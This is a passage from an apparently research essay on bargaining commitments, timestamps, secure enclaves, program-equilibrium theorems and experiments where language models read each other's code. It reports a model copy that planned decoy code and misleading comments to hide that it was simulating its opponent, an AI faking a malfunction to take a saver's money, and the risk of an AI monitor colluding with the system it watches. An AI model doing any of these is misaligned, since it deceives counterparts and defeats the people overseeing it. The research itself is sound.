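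In January, Bob could seal nine texts, each demanding a different whole-dollar amount from $1 to $9. Once he learns Alice's policy in March, he could open the demand for $9 if she yields and the one for $5 if she refuses. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) staged a similar trick in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. They announced that a PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the next president, published the hash of the prediction and promised to reveal it after the election. De Weger (2007) explained in a mailing-list post, *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, that they had made many predictions with the same hash. They could do this because they used MD5, a weak hash function. With a sound function, Bob needs a separate seal for each demand, but he can get as many as he wants. An authority's certificates don't name him, so Alice can't tell how many he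 has.

Todd gives the example of someone who wants to prove what a colleague wrote in an online chat a year ago. A timestamp on the chat log isn't enough, because the person offering it could have stamped two conflicting logs. But to have a reason to do that, they would have needed to know a year ago that the remark would matter. For the same reason, Haber and Stornetta suggest that companies stamp all their records routinely, before anyone knows which will be important. If a company stamps a daily log of its documents, an auditor can also see whether any are missing. A board that had stamped its minutes every month for years, including those of the meeting that fixed the $9, would have much better evidence than one that stamped a single resolution.

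Alice could also accept only texts that Bob had entered in a public register, each with a deposit that he would forfeit if he demanded anything else. If he registered nine contradictory demands, he would lose at least eight deposits.

Even with a single secret seal, Bob can choose whether to open it. He can seal a demand for $9, open it if Alice yields, and otherwise keep it secret and ask for $5. As with any revocable commitment, the January date doesn't show why he kept to the demand in March.

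A date also can't rule out that Bob predicted Alice's policy from her published design or guessed it from her maker's earlier systems. The maker could prevent such guesses by letting a random number published in February decide whether Alice yields, so that no January commitment could depend on the result. But Bob would still know the odds, so to remove his incentive to demand $9, the maker would have to set the chance of yielding below 5/9, as in Yudkowsky's lottery.

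Finally, the dated text may not have bound Bob to anything. Suppose he stamps "I will demand $9" in January but doesn't sign a contract with a penalty until March, after reading Alice's code. Both documents are authentic, but the commitment dates from March. Alice needs to know when Bob became bound. Todd similarly notes that timestamps alone can't stop a landowner from selling the same plot twice. Bitcoin does stop people from spending the same money twice, so a deposit locked on such a ledger can prove that Bob was bound and when.

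### Boomerang

The Boomerang protocol keeps every commitment tentative for a fixed period. When two commitments clash, it uses their dates to decide which should give way, regardless of why they were made. It needs a shared system, such as the Ethereum ledger or an international body, to settle when each commitment was published. Before a commitment's tentative period ends, its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it, and opens the seal afterwards. The decision can depend on another participant's decision only if that participant's tentative period ends first.

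A game of Chicken illustrates the protocol. If both drivers go straight, each loses 100 points. If one goes straight and the other swerves, the first gains 10 and the second loses 20. The tentative period is one minute.

- At 0:01, Alice publishes a commitment to go straight. Bob doesn't see it in time and does the same at 0:02.
- At 0:53, Bob seals a decision to withdraw unless Alice does. At 0:55, Alice seals a decision not to withdraw.
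- Her tentative period ends at 1:01 and his at 1:02. They then open their seals, and Bob swerves.

In the ordinary game, they would have crashed. An additional rule lets them bargain in the meantime. At 0:37, Bob could offer that if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly admit that she is the braver driver, and pay her one point. She would get 11 points instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

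The decisions must stay secret until the tentative period ends. If Alice could prove at 0:10 that she would never withdraw, she would again be throwing away the steering wheel, and drivers would race to do so first. The protocol therefore allows anyone who learns a final decision early to cancel the commitment. If Alice told Bob her decision, he would probably cancel the commitment.

The author admits that a proxy could defeat this rule. Alice announces her decision publicly and pays a reliable proxy to add the salt, seal the decision and submit it for her. As long as the proxy keeps the salt secret, everyone believes her announcement but nobody can cancel her commitment. The secure hardware described in the next part would work very well as the proxy, since anyone could check that its program would seal exactly what Alice announced.

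The author expects that the hardest part will be getting agents to make their commitments within the system. Even if they do, the protocol gives priority to whoever publishes first, even if only by a second. A counterpart that committed to $9 because it had read Alice's code would have the same priority as a board with a real budget limit.

### Choosing a commitment inside an enclave

A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is an isolated area of a processor whose design prevents other software, and even the computer's owner, from reading or changing what runs inside. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, mention versions by Intel, AMD and ARM, and report that the protection slows one family of Nvidia's AI chips by no more than 7%.

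Remote attestation lets outsiders check what ran in the enclave. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and certifies it. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's hash, and it later signs that hash together with the program's output. Alice verifies the signature and compares the hash with the hash of a program she has read.

Bob could use this to show that he chose his commitment without using any information about her:

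1. He publishes a decision program, including the hash of any AI model it uses, and gets a timestamp for it.
2. The program runs in an enclave without a network connection. It accepts only a fixed list of inputs, such as Bob's accounts and the value of what he wants to divide, and logs them all.
3. It chooses a demand and issues an order that locks up a deposit, which Bob loses if he accepts less.
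4. The chip signs the program's hash, the log and the demand.

Bob could do this long after Alice had become famous, when a timestamp would no longer help him. Alice would read the log and check that none of the inputs concerned her.

But Bob could have read Alice's code and then written a program that has no access to it, just as a well-informed board can send out an uninformed clerk to demand $9. The attestation would still be accurate. Alice would have more reason to trust a program that Bob's company had already used for years in all its purchases.

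The inputs are also hard to vet. If Alice's policy is either to yield or to refuse, Bob can pass it to the program in a single bit, for example by rounding a budget figure up if she yields and down if she refuses. She could spot this in a short program by checking whether the rounding affects the demand, but probably not in a large neural network. It would be safer for somebody else to supply the inputs, or for Bob to fix them before he could have known her policy.

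### Knowledge already in the model

If Alice's design was on the internet, an AI model may have learned a good deal about her in training. That information would be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The model could then predict that she will yield, even though the log would list nothing about her.

An old model avoids the problem, because weights timestamped before anyone designed Alice can't contain her design, whatever data went into them. Such a model may be less capable than current ones, though, and it could still have learned how negotiators usually respond.

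With a newer model, Bob would have to prove what it was trained on. In one possible procedure, the developer first seals the training data, in the order it will be used, along with any random choices. During training, the developer regularly saves the weights and gets a timestamp for each copy. An auditor then uses a public random number to pick some of the intervals between copies, repeats the training for those intervals, and compares the results with the saved copies. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the auditor has to tolerate small discrepancies.

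Spot checks like these would detect large-scale cheating but could easily miss small-scale cheating. If the auditor repeats 20 out of 1,000 intervals and Bob slipped Alice's code into only one, the chance of choosing that interval is 2%. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have to repeat 900 intervals. The developer could instead do all the training in enclaves that log the data, but Alice would then have to trust the hardware for the whole training run.

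Even with a complete and honest list of the data, someone would have to establish that none of it concerned Alice. The data might describe her without naming her, or contain transcripts from systems built like her. Bob could remove everything about how people and machines respond to ultimatums, but the resulting model would be a poor negotiator. If he leaves that material in, he can show at most that the model had no information specific to Alice.

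An enclave could also test for independence directly. It could run the model once with a note saying the counterpart always yields and once with a note saying the counterpart always refuses, then report whether the demand changed. A model that demands $9 both times isn't responding to what it has been told about its counterpart. But the test wouldn't show why Bob trained it that way.

### Hidden copies and repeated runs

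Schlegel and Sun point out that software agents could keep hidden copies of information they claim to have forgotten unless technology prevents it. An enclave can guarantee that it has deleted what it held, but not that no copies exist elsewhere. Bob could run a second copy of his model outside, let it study Alice, and follow its advice on which program and inputs to use in the enclave.

He could also run the program repeatedly and publish only the run he likes. AI models usually choose partly at random, so if his model demands $9 in one run out of ten, he will almost certainly get that demand with enough attempts. One-time programs, which can run only once before their secrets are destroyed, would prevent him from rerunning the same copy. Schlegel and Sun note that practical versions rely on enclaves.

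Another solution is to use a public random number. Bob stamps the program and its inputs before noon, and the program takes all its random choices from the number published at noon. Only one result is then possible, and he can't know it beforehand. But he might stamp a hundred slightly different programs and show Alice one that produced $9, just as he could open one seal out of nine. To prevent this, Alice could require him to lock up a deposit for each program before noon and lose it unless he follows that program's result. If he stamped a hundred programs and 90 of them chose $5, he would lose at least 90 deposits by demanding $9.

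### Letting an auditor look and forget

Bob may have good reasons to keep his evidence private. Records showing that he fixed his budget before he heard of Alice could also reveal to other buyers how much he is willing to pay.

In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) study a similar problem. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but an investor who has heard the description no longer needs to pay. In their solution, each side sends an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals everything. If the agents agree on a price, the enclave releases the idea and the payment. Otherwise, it deletes the conversation.

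An origin check could work in the same way. Alice would send an auditing program into an enclave that held Bob's minutes, messages and model, and only a verdict would come out. The program could read far more than Bob would publish. It couldn't verify that he had handed over everything, but routinely timestamped daily logs would help reveal gaps.

However, enclaves also let people disguise commitments. Stephenson and colleagues note that an investor who gives their agent a low budget may be committing to a low price. Suppose an idea is worth $10 to the investor and $2 to the inventor without a deal. The agents would split the gain equally, so the price would be $6. If the investor's agent has only $3, the inventor still does better by accepting than by leaving with $2. The investor risks losing deals with inventors whose ideas are worth more than $3 to them without a deal. This is Schelling's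 example of the board and its agent again, and an attestation of the budget wouldn't show why the investor set it at $3.

If the idea can be divided, though, the inventor can defend against this by revealing only half, selling that half for $3 and keeping the other half, which is worth $1 without a deal. The inventor then has $4 in total, and the investor gains only $2, compared with $4 if there had been no cap. Alice can't do anything similar in the $10 game because she has nothing to withhold.

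### Forgetting as a bargaining tactic

Schlegel and Sun analyse what happens if players can credibly forget. They imagine a pill that erases chosen memories and assume that the other players can see who takes it. In their formal model, a player who has taken the pill can no longer tell certain histories of the game apart.

In one example, a shopkeeper faces the same customer on two days. The customer would pay up to the same amount each day, between 0 and 1, but the shopkeeper doesn't know that amount. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, anyone who buys at 0.3 pays 0.6 the next day, so customers are reluctant to buy, and the shopkeeper earns 0.45 on average. A forgetful shopkeeper charges 0.5 both times and earns 0.50 on average. The forgetful shopkeeper earns more because customers don't have to fear that the shopkeeper will use what they reveal.

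Credible forgetting could help Bob follow the independence rule. If he had to study Alice for another purpose, such as checking whether she pays her debts, he could delete what he had learned and then choose his demand.

But another of their examples shows how a bargainer can exploit forgetting. A carpet seller asks $10,000 for a rug that is worth $2,000 to the seller and $12,000 to the buyer, who offers $4,000. Each may be too stubborn to change their price. Normally, as in Abreu and Gul's model, each waits for the other to give in. Suppose the buyer takes a pill that makes them keep forgetting how long they have been waiting. The seller realises that holding out won't influence someone who can't remember it, and in one equilibrium accepts the $4,000. The buyer gets $8,000 of the $10,000 gain from trade.

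The buyer could prove that they had no memory of what the seller did, but they took the pill because they expected the seller to give in. An enclave that verifiably deletes information lets Bob use the same tactic, which is a version of the blindfold discussed earlier.

### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring how long memory operations take, observing which parts of memory a program uses, and exploiting work that processors do in advance. Leaked secrets would mostly harm Bob. Alice's main concern is forgery, because anyone who obtains a chip's signing key can attest to a computation that never took place. Bob may be unusually well placed to obtain the key, since the chip could be in his own office. Stephenson and colleagues recommend additional proof that the hardware is in a cloud provider's data centre.

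They also propose dividing a secret among several enclaves from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each provider's breach has a probability p of being detected, and each colluding provider pays a penalty C if any breach comes to light. By their formula, the arrangement protects secrets worth up to

kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

If each provider faces a 10% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, one provider can protect about $110,000, five about $3.5 million and ten about $18.7 million. Alice could similarly insist on matching attestations from several manufacturers' chips. The calculation assumes independent detections, which may not hold if the chips share a design flaw. The protection also has to grow with the stakes, because security that is ample for a company's purchasing budget may be far too low for a dispute between governments.

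### Whether AI agents use the evidence

Attestations help Alice only if she responds to them sensibly. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten language models in the role of an inventor's agent. They varied the information each model received about its surroundings and had another model score, from 0 to 1, how much of the invention the agent revealed. A tool that returned "true" or "false" simulated the attestation. The average scores across 2,000 runs were as follows.

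| What the model learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It was in an enclave, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed than when they had only the claim. When the attestation passed, seven revealed more and three less. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53.

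Revealing an invention is different from yielding to an ultimatum, and newer models may handle attestations better. But if Alice treated claims of independence as these models on average treated claims of security, Bob would gain a lot by claiming independence and almost nothing more by proving it. A dishonest Bob could avoid the penalty for a failed attestation by not offering one.

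## Theorems about inspecting a counterpart's code

With an attestation, Alice can be sure which program will make Bob's demand, and she can read that program before she answers. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied players who act through programs that can read each other's code, mostly to find out when they will cooperate. Alice can use the same methods to learn what Bob's program would demand from her and from others, but not why he submitted it.

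### Copies, proofs and simulations

In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other player's code and then chooses an action. Theorists usually illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other loses $1. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so two players who choose their actions directly will both defect.

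In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs can do better. One such program, now called CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get $2. If one player switched to a program with different code, the other's CliqueBot would defect, and the player who switched would get nothing at best. Programs like this can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing strategies independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could still get if the others did their best to hurt them.

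In the $10 game, a hostile counterpart can leave a player with nothing by demanding all $10, so a split of $9 for Bob and $1 for Alice qualifies, as does an even one. Each program would demand its share of the split if it recognised the other's code, and $10 if it didn't. Being able to read code therefore doesn't determine how the players divide the money.

CliqueBot is also fragile. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if someone from another community writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other. CliqueBot only compares texts and does not check how a program with a different text would behave.

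Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes FairBot, a program that looks at behaviour instead. Barász, Christiano and colleagues analysed it in 2014. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. The symbol φ stands for "both FairBots cooperate", and □φ stands for "φ has a proof".

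1. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so φ is true.
2. The proof system can check this reasoning from the two programs' code, so it proves □φ → φ.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ.
4. A proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

FairBot may search forever for a proof. Andrew Critch's version, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), considers only proofs up to some length k. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, though nobody has yet calculated how large k must be. If the proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

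Other programs simulate their counterpart. In a design by Caspar Oesterheld, the program cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one program in the chain cooperates without running a simulation and the rest copy it. If ε is 1%, the chain is 100 programs long on average, and a program that always defects can exploit the design 1% of the time.

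Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because anyone can run a large neural network, even if they can't prove anything about it. But with three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the process may never end. They solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that the programs stop together. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

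Alice can apply the policy-change test by using proofs or simulations to work out what Bob's program would demand from a program that always demands $5.

### One program, two makers

Suppose Bob submits a program with two lines:

1. Receive the other program's code.
2. Demand $9.

Alice can see immediately that the commitment demands $9 from everybody, including those who refuse. Judged by its behaviour alone, it is independent of her policy.

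But two different makers could have written it. One is a purchasing office that takes the figure from its annual budget. The other reads Alice's code, works out which demand will pay best against it, and writes that number into the second line. We can treat each maker as a procedure that takes Alice's policy as input and returns a program.

| | Program if Alice yields | Program if Alice refuses |
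|---|---|---|
| Maker with a fixed budget | "Demand $9" | "Demand $9" |
| Maker that best-responds | "Demand $9" | "Demand $5" |

The second maker does all its adapting before the program exists. If Alice yields, both makers give her the same text, and anything she computes from it will also be the same. She therefore cannot distinguish the makers by proof or simulation, however much computing power she has.

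Some code does reveal its origin. A program that demands $9 from Alice and $5 from everyone else was clearly written with her in mind. But a maker who expects an inspection can avoid leaving such clues, and a demand that is just a number contains none.

To test the origin, Alice needs the maker's whole procedure, everything it used, and any random choices it made. She then replaces her policy with that of an agent known to refuse everyone, leaves the rest unchanged, and runs the procedure again. The maker with a fixed budget still writes "demand $9", but the other maker now writes "demand $5", so its original demand was responsive and Alice should refuse it.

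She has to make the replacement everywhere, including in any published design or forecast that the maker used.

This is feasible for some makers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, built something close to the second maker. In their system, a language model reads an opponent's code, writes a program to play against it, and revises the program using its scores and the results of automated tests. An auditor could replace the opponent's code with a refuser's and see what program the model writes.

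However, Bob might present a false maker. He could write a second program whose only instruction is "write a program that demands $9" and claim that it produced the first. Every rerun would produce a program that demands $9. Alice would then have to check where the maker came from, and keep tracing back until she reached something she had separate reasons to trust, such as a procedure with a timestamp from before anyone designed her.

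A maker might also recognise the rerun. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) warns that simulation only works if the simulated agent can't tell it from reality, which may become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable. If Bob demands $9 from a real refuser, he loses the $5 he could have had, but he loses nothing by making the same demand in a rerun, so a maker that notices the difference can appear stubborn without losing any money.

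Most makers today are people or institutions, and nobody can rerun them. Alice could ask a company's board what it would have demanded if she had been a refuser, but the members would know why she was asking. If the company's rules determine its demands, she can apply those rules to an imaginary refuser, but she can't rerun the meeting that adopted them.

She could instead look at how the board has treated other counterparts. If it demanded $9 from ten sellers who were well known for refusing, and lost all ten deals, its latest demand is probably not a response to her. This isn't conclusive, since a board might accept ten losses to build a reputation for stubbornness.

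### Limits of code analysis

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, a counterpart's program might lower its demand only after some other calculation finishes, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary calculation will finish.

Alice can sometimes check whether a program opens her code at all, which is easier than checking whether its output depends on her code. Cooper and colleagues wanted their programs to ignore any output that depended on another program's private random numbers. Since no program can always detect this dependence, theirs similarly check whether the other program looks at those numbers at all. If Alice accepted only programs that never open her code, she would wrongly reject one that opened it just to check that she could pay.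 She could also accept a program whose maker had read her code beforehand.

She could also insist that every program finish within a set time, and then run Bob's program to find out what it demands from any particular counterpart. But she couldn't run it against every possible counterpart, and a general proof might be too long to find.

Alice also learns little from a failed search for a proof, because the statement may still be true. This matters if, for example, Bob's program demands $9 unless it can prove, within a certain length, that Alice will refuse. To predict the demand, Alice may have to prove that no such proof exists. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, show that proving a search fails can take a longer proof than the search itself allowed. They studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs and settled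 the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on how long these proofs of failure must be, which is an open problem.

Critch and two co-authors left open what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, but the question has since been settled. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into one of the same length, so the two proof searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate with a program that defects, which it never does. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates and loses.

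Alice faces a similar choice. If she yields unless she can prove that a demand was responsive, Bob gains by making the proof hard to find. If she instead refuses unless she can prove that the demand was independent, she will often end up in conflict with honest counterparts who can't supply a proof.

Careful readers can misjudge even very short programs. Critch and the same co-authors described a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every program once it can search for long enough proofs. If it can prove that it will defect, it can also prove that its cooperation would imply the other's defection, because a false statement implies anything. Such a proof would therefore make it defect, and Löb's theorem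 then guarantees that one exists. A computer has checked this and their other results, using about 159,000 lines of code, most of it written by AI agents.

Bob can also deliberately make his program hard to understand. It might contain the hash of a secret phrase and settle for $5 with anyone whose code includes that phrase. Alice would see that the program makes an exception, but not for whom. If Bob's program were a neural network, she might not even see that it makes an exception. Lin and colleagues describe such networks as incomprehensible to other agents, which is why their system writes ordinary code.

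Finally, Bob could show Alice fake code, or change the program after she has inspected it. Kovařík and colleagues list both among the limitations of simulation. An attestation helps if the attested program itself issues the binding order, so that Bob has no chance to substitute another program.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by not having agents share code. Each agent proposes an action, sees the other's proposal, and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. This suits agents who are still free to choose, but if Bob has already bound himself to $9, he can decline to commit.

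### When inspection is costly or harmful

Kovařík and colleagues study a player who can pay to simulate another. In their main example, a saver with $100,000 considers hiring a company's AI to manage the money. If the AI behaves honestly, it earns $50,000, which the saver and the company split. But the company could tell it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. The saver expects this and doesn't hire the AI.

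Suppose the saver can spend $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, the saver still stays away. In another, the company cheats 7% of the time, and the saver simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking.

- Trusting blindly earns the saver 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000, or $16,250 on average. Simulating earns 0.93 × $25,000 − $7,000, which is the same.
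- The company gets $25,000 by being honest. Cheating succeeds one time in six, and a sixth of $150,000 is also $25,000.

Both are much better off than if the saver had stayed away. If simulation cost only $1,000, the company would cheat 1% of the time, but the saver would still simulate five times in six. This is because how often the saver must simulate to make cheating unprofitable depends on what the company stands to gain, not on the cost of simulation.

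Origin checks would probably work in much the same way. If nobody disguised their commitments, Alice would have no reason to spend resources on checking, and disguising them would become worthwhile again. As long as she decides case by case whether to check, some disguises will remain. She could eliminate them only by committing in advance to check often enough.

Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100 points. One partner protects their share with a four-letter password. Without simulation, the other partner wouldn't risk guessing, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to jail. If simulation is easy, that partner could learn the password and steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the business.

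Inspection may hurt only the inspecting player. The model assumes that a player who simulates another plays the best response to what they find. In Chicken, if one driver always simulates the other, the simulated driver can safely go straight, and the outcome that favours the simulating driver is no longer an equilibrium. Alice would likewise concede $9 to Bob in the $10 game unless she had fixed her policy before reading his code.

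### Revealing information on conditions

Bob can use an auditing program in an enclave to share evidence without revealing everything else it contains. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies another method, in which players make disclosure depend on what the other player's program will do.

Their example involves two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first offers a split, and they fight if the second rejects it. The first doesn't know how strong the second's army is, and may offer too little because it thinks the army is probably weak. Inspectors could show that the army is strong, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The first country won't attack without knowing where the weak point is, because it is equally likely to be in either of two places and the country would lose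 more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. The second country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if its army is strong, the two countries go to war.

With conditional disclosure, the second country can make inspections conditional on the first having bound itself to accept an agreed split and not exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such arrangements can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could expect if the others punished them without revealing anything. Conditional disclosure can therefore prevent wars caused by hidden information.

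They also provide a program that does this. It discloses and keeps to the agreement if the other programs do the same. As in Oesterheld's design, it sometimes does so without checking them, so that the mutual simulation ends. A cheat can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the largest possible payoff. If u is $10 and ε is 1%, the most a cheat can gain is about 20 cents.

Bob could use such a program to disclose the records of how he fixed his demand. It would show them to Alice's program only if hers was bound to yield if they proved that he had fixed the demand independently of her policy, and to ignore everything else in them, such as the least he would accept. Alice's program could still refuse the demand if the records didn't prove independence.

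But in this model, players can withhold their private information and can't falsify it, whereas Alice's main worry is that Bob's records are false. Conditional disclosure gives an honest Bob a safe way to share evidence, but it doesn't help Alice recognise a forgery.

Sharing code is risky because a program may contain the private information it is supposed to protect. If Bob's code includes the line "accept anything above $3", Alice learns his limit before he has agreed to disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping such information in a separate module. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies read each other in full but can report only what the agents' disclosure rules allow. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that agents would still have to show that the code they shared governs their behaviour.

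### Seeing only part of a program

Agents will often know less about each other than these theorems assume. They might be able to question each other but not see any code, or they might know only that they were built from the same base model. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for each program it might be facing.

They prove that this information makes no difference if each player has "undetectable deviations", meaning that a player can replace any program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whichever action the player likes. The possible outcomes, at least when nobody randomises, are then the same as if the players had chosen their actions directly. For instance, if Alice only sees how Bob's program behaves on a known set of test cases, he can change what it does in every other case without her noticing.

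The theorem is about hidden actions, but the same problem arises when origins are hidden. Alice can't treat two makers differently if she sees the same thing from both, and even with full access to the two-line program, she learns nothing about its maker.

In simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues varied transparency, meaning how much eight programs could tell about each other, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the other program's exact identity). They also varied how sure a program had to be before it cooperated, and let more successful programs spread. When programs required 80% confidence, every population ended in mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. When they required 50%, cooperation appeared at 0.14 or 0.07, depending on whether the programs received information about behaviour or about code. Programs that required certainty cooperated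 only with full transparency.

The exact thresholds depend on these eight small programs and on the unsettled outcomes of two pairings among them. But the experiment also points to a risk in letting AI agents read each other's code to check commitments. Developers sometimes use one AI system to watch another, and cooperation between the two could mean colluding against the people overseeing them. Access to each other's code might make this easier.

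## Experiments with AI models that show their code or reasoning

Proof searches and exact simulations suit short programs. In practice, agents that read each other's code will probably be language models, which can read it more as a programmer would. Researchers have begun to test how well these models read code and what they write when they know an opponent will read it. Some researchers also examine models' written reasoning for evidence of their motives. None of these experiments directly tests whether a model can tell why a counterpart made a commitment, but several address part of the problem.

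### Reading a program

The first large trial, a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament held by members of the forum LessWrong in 2013, was a failure. Each program received its opponent's source code and could analyse it in any way, but *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts that this analysis went so badly that the top three programs ignored the code and played at random. A successor tournament in 2014 gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate each other, so entrants didn't have to write their own.

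Language models read such programs much better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with random strings, so it was relying mostly on the code's logic. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

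Alice needs to make a similar prediction when she asks what Bob's program would demand from a known refuser. Newer models would probably do better than these. But the strategies came from a public library that the models may have seen in training, and the people who wrote the strategies weren't trying to mislead anyone.

Language models can also partly overcome the fragility of CliqueBot, which defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 copies to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the copies coordinate. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306.

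### Writing a program that an opponent will read

In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 played ten matches in a row against each other, and the researchers ran each pairing ten times. Before each match, each copy saw the program its opponent had used in the previous one. It then wrote a private plan in plain language and turned it into a program that could read the opponent's current code during the match.

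They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which two players collect red and blue coins on a small grid. A player earns a point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. Some copies were told only to maximise their score. Others were told to maximise it as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving anyone. A third group was allowed to deceive wherever it helped, but was told to describe the deception in the private plan and keep it out of the code.

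One of the deceptive copies noticed that its opponent in the coin game followed a fixed rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this, it planned to add a decoy function that looked like an ordinary strategy, never mention simulation, and describe the method in the comments as a slightly improved version of that strategy. The finished program had no decoy or comments and relied instead on bland names. Anyone who traced the program's steps would find the prediction and a version of the opponent's rule, and could conclude that the copy had studied that opponent.

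Bob's two-line program would give Alice no such clue, so disguised commitments are probably easier to hide than the tricks in this experiment.

The deceptive copies did not score substantially higher than their opponents, and all three groups did best against cooperative copies. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to simulate a population in which more successful types spread, either the deceptive type or the cooperative type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mixture. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers took over.

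The experiment also includes something close to an origin check. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each new program and plan with the opponent's previous ones and classified how the author had responded. It labelled only 9.9% of responses from the second match onwards "independent development", meaning that the program had no clear link to what the opponent had done.

GPT-4o had a great advantage over Alice because it could read the private plans, but it only looked for visible links. It did not show the author a different opponent and check whether the program changed. It could therefore have missed an author who adapted without leaving visible evidence, or found a link where the author would have written the same program anyway.

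By the earlier calculation, Alice gains by yielding to a $9 demand only if the chance that it is independent is above 80%. If the 9.9% is roughly right, it suggests that among agents that see each other's code before every match, she should start out assuming that a demand of unknown origin is responsive. Independent demands would presumably be more common among agents that meet only once and know little about each other.

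Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced how much each program used its opponent's code while running. This use was highest in the first match, when the programs' authors had no earlier program to study, and then fell sharply. The authors kept adapting, but now between matches, before writing the next program. If Alice accepted only programs that never open her code, she would have become less suspicious of these agents just as their authors began to study their opponents.

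Lin and colleagues built a best-responding system designed solely for this kind of adaptation. They tested it on coordination games and on a task in which agents gather food together. Responding to the other side is harmless in these settings because both sides want their actions to fit together. In the $10 game, the same method would find the highest demand that Alice accepts.

### Strategies written in plain language

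Glass uses the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, in which each strategy is a short document in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has a sum of money and either splits it equally with the other player or takes it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides which choice the dictator's document implies. Glass entered nine strategies and had Claude Opus 4.6 decide all 81 combinations, including each strategy against itself.

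The most successful strategy, Mirror, shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Second and third were two strategies that also consider how the recipient treats others:

- **Cooperation coalition** shares with cooperative strategies, but takes from any that are so generous that they share with takers.
- **Chivalry** treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares.

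The coalition and Chivalry both share with cooperators and punish takers, yet they take from each other because the coalition punishes unconditional sharers and Chivalry punishes anyone who does that. When Glass simulated populations of these strategies, total welfare under the two norms differed by only about 0.3%, so the conflict between them achieves very little.

Two agents that both follow an independence rule could clash in the same way. One might check only whether a commitment would have changed if its own policy had been different, while the other also checks what the counterpart believed. The second would refuse some commitments that the first considers honest, and the first might interpret that refusal as an attempt to get a better deal.

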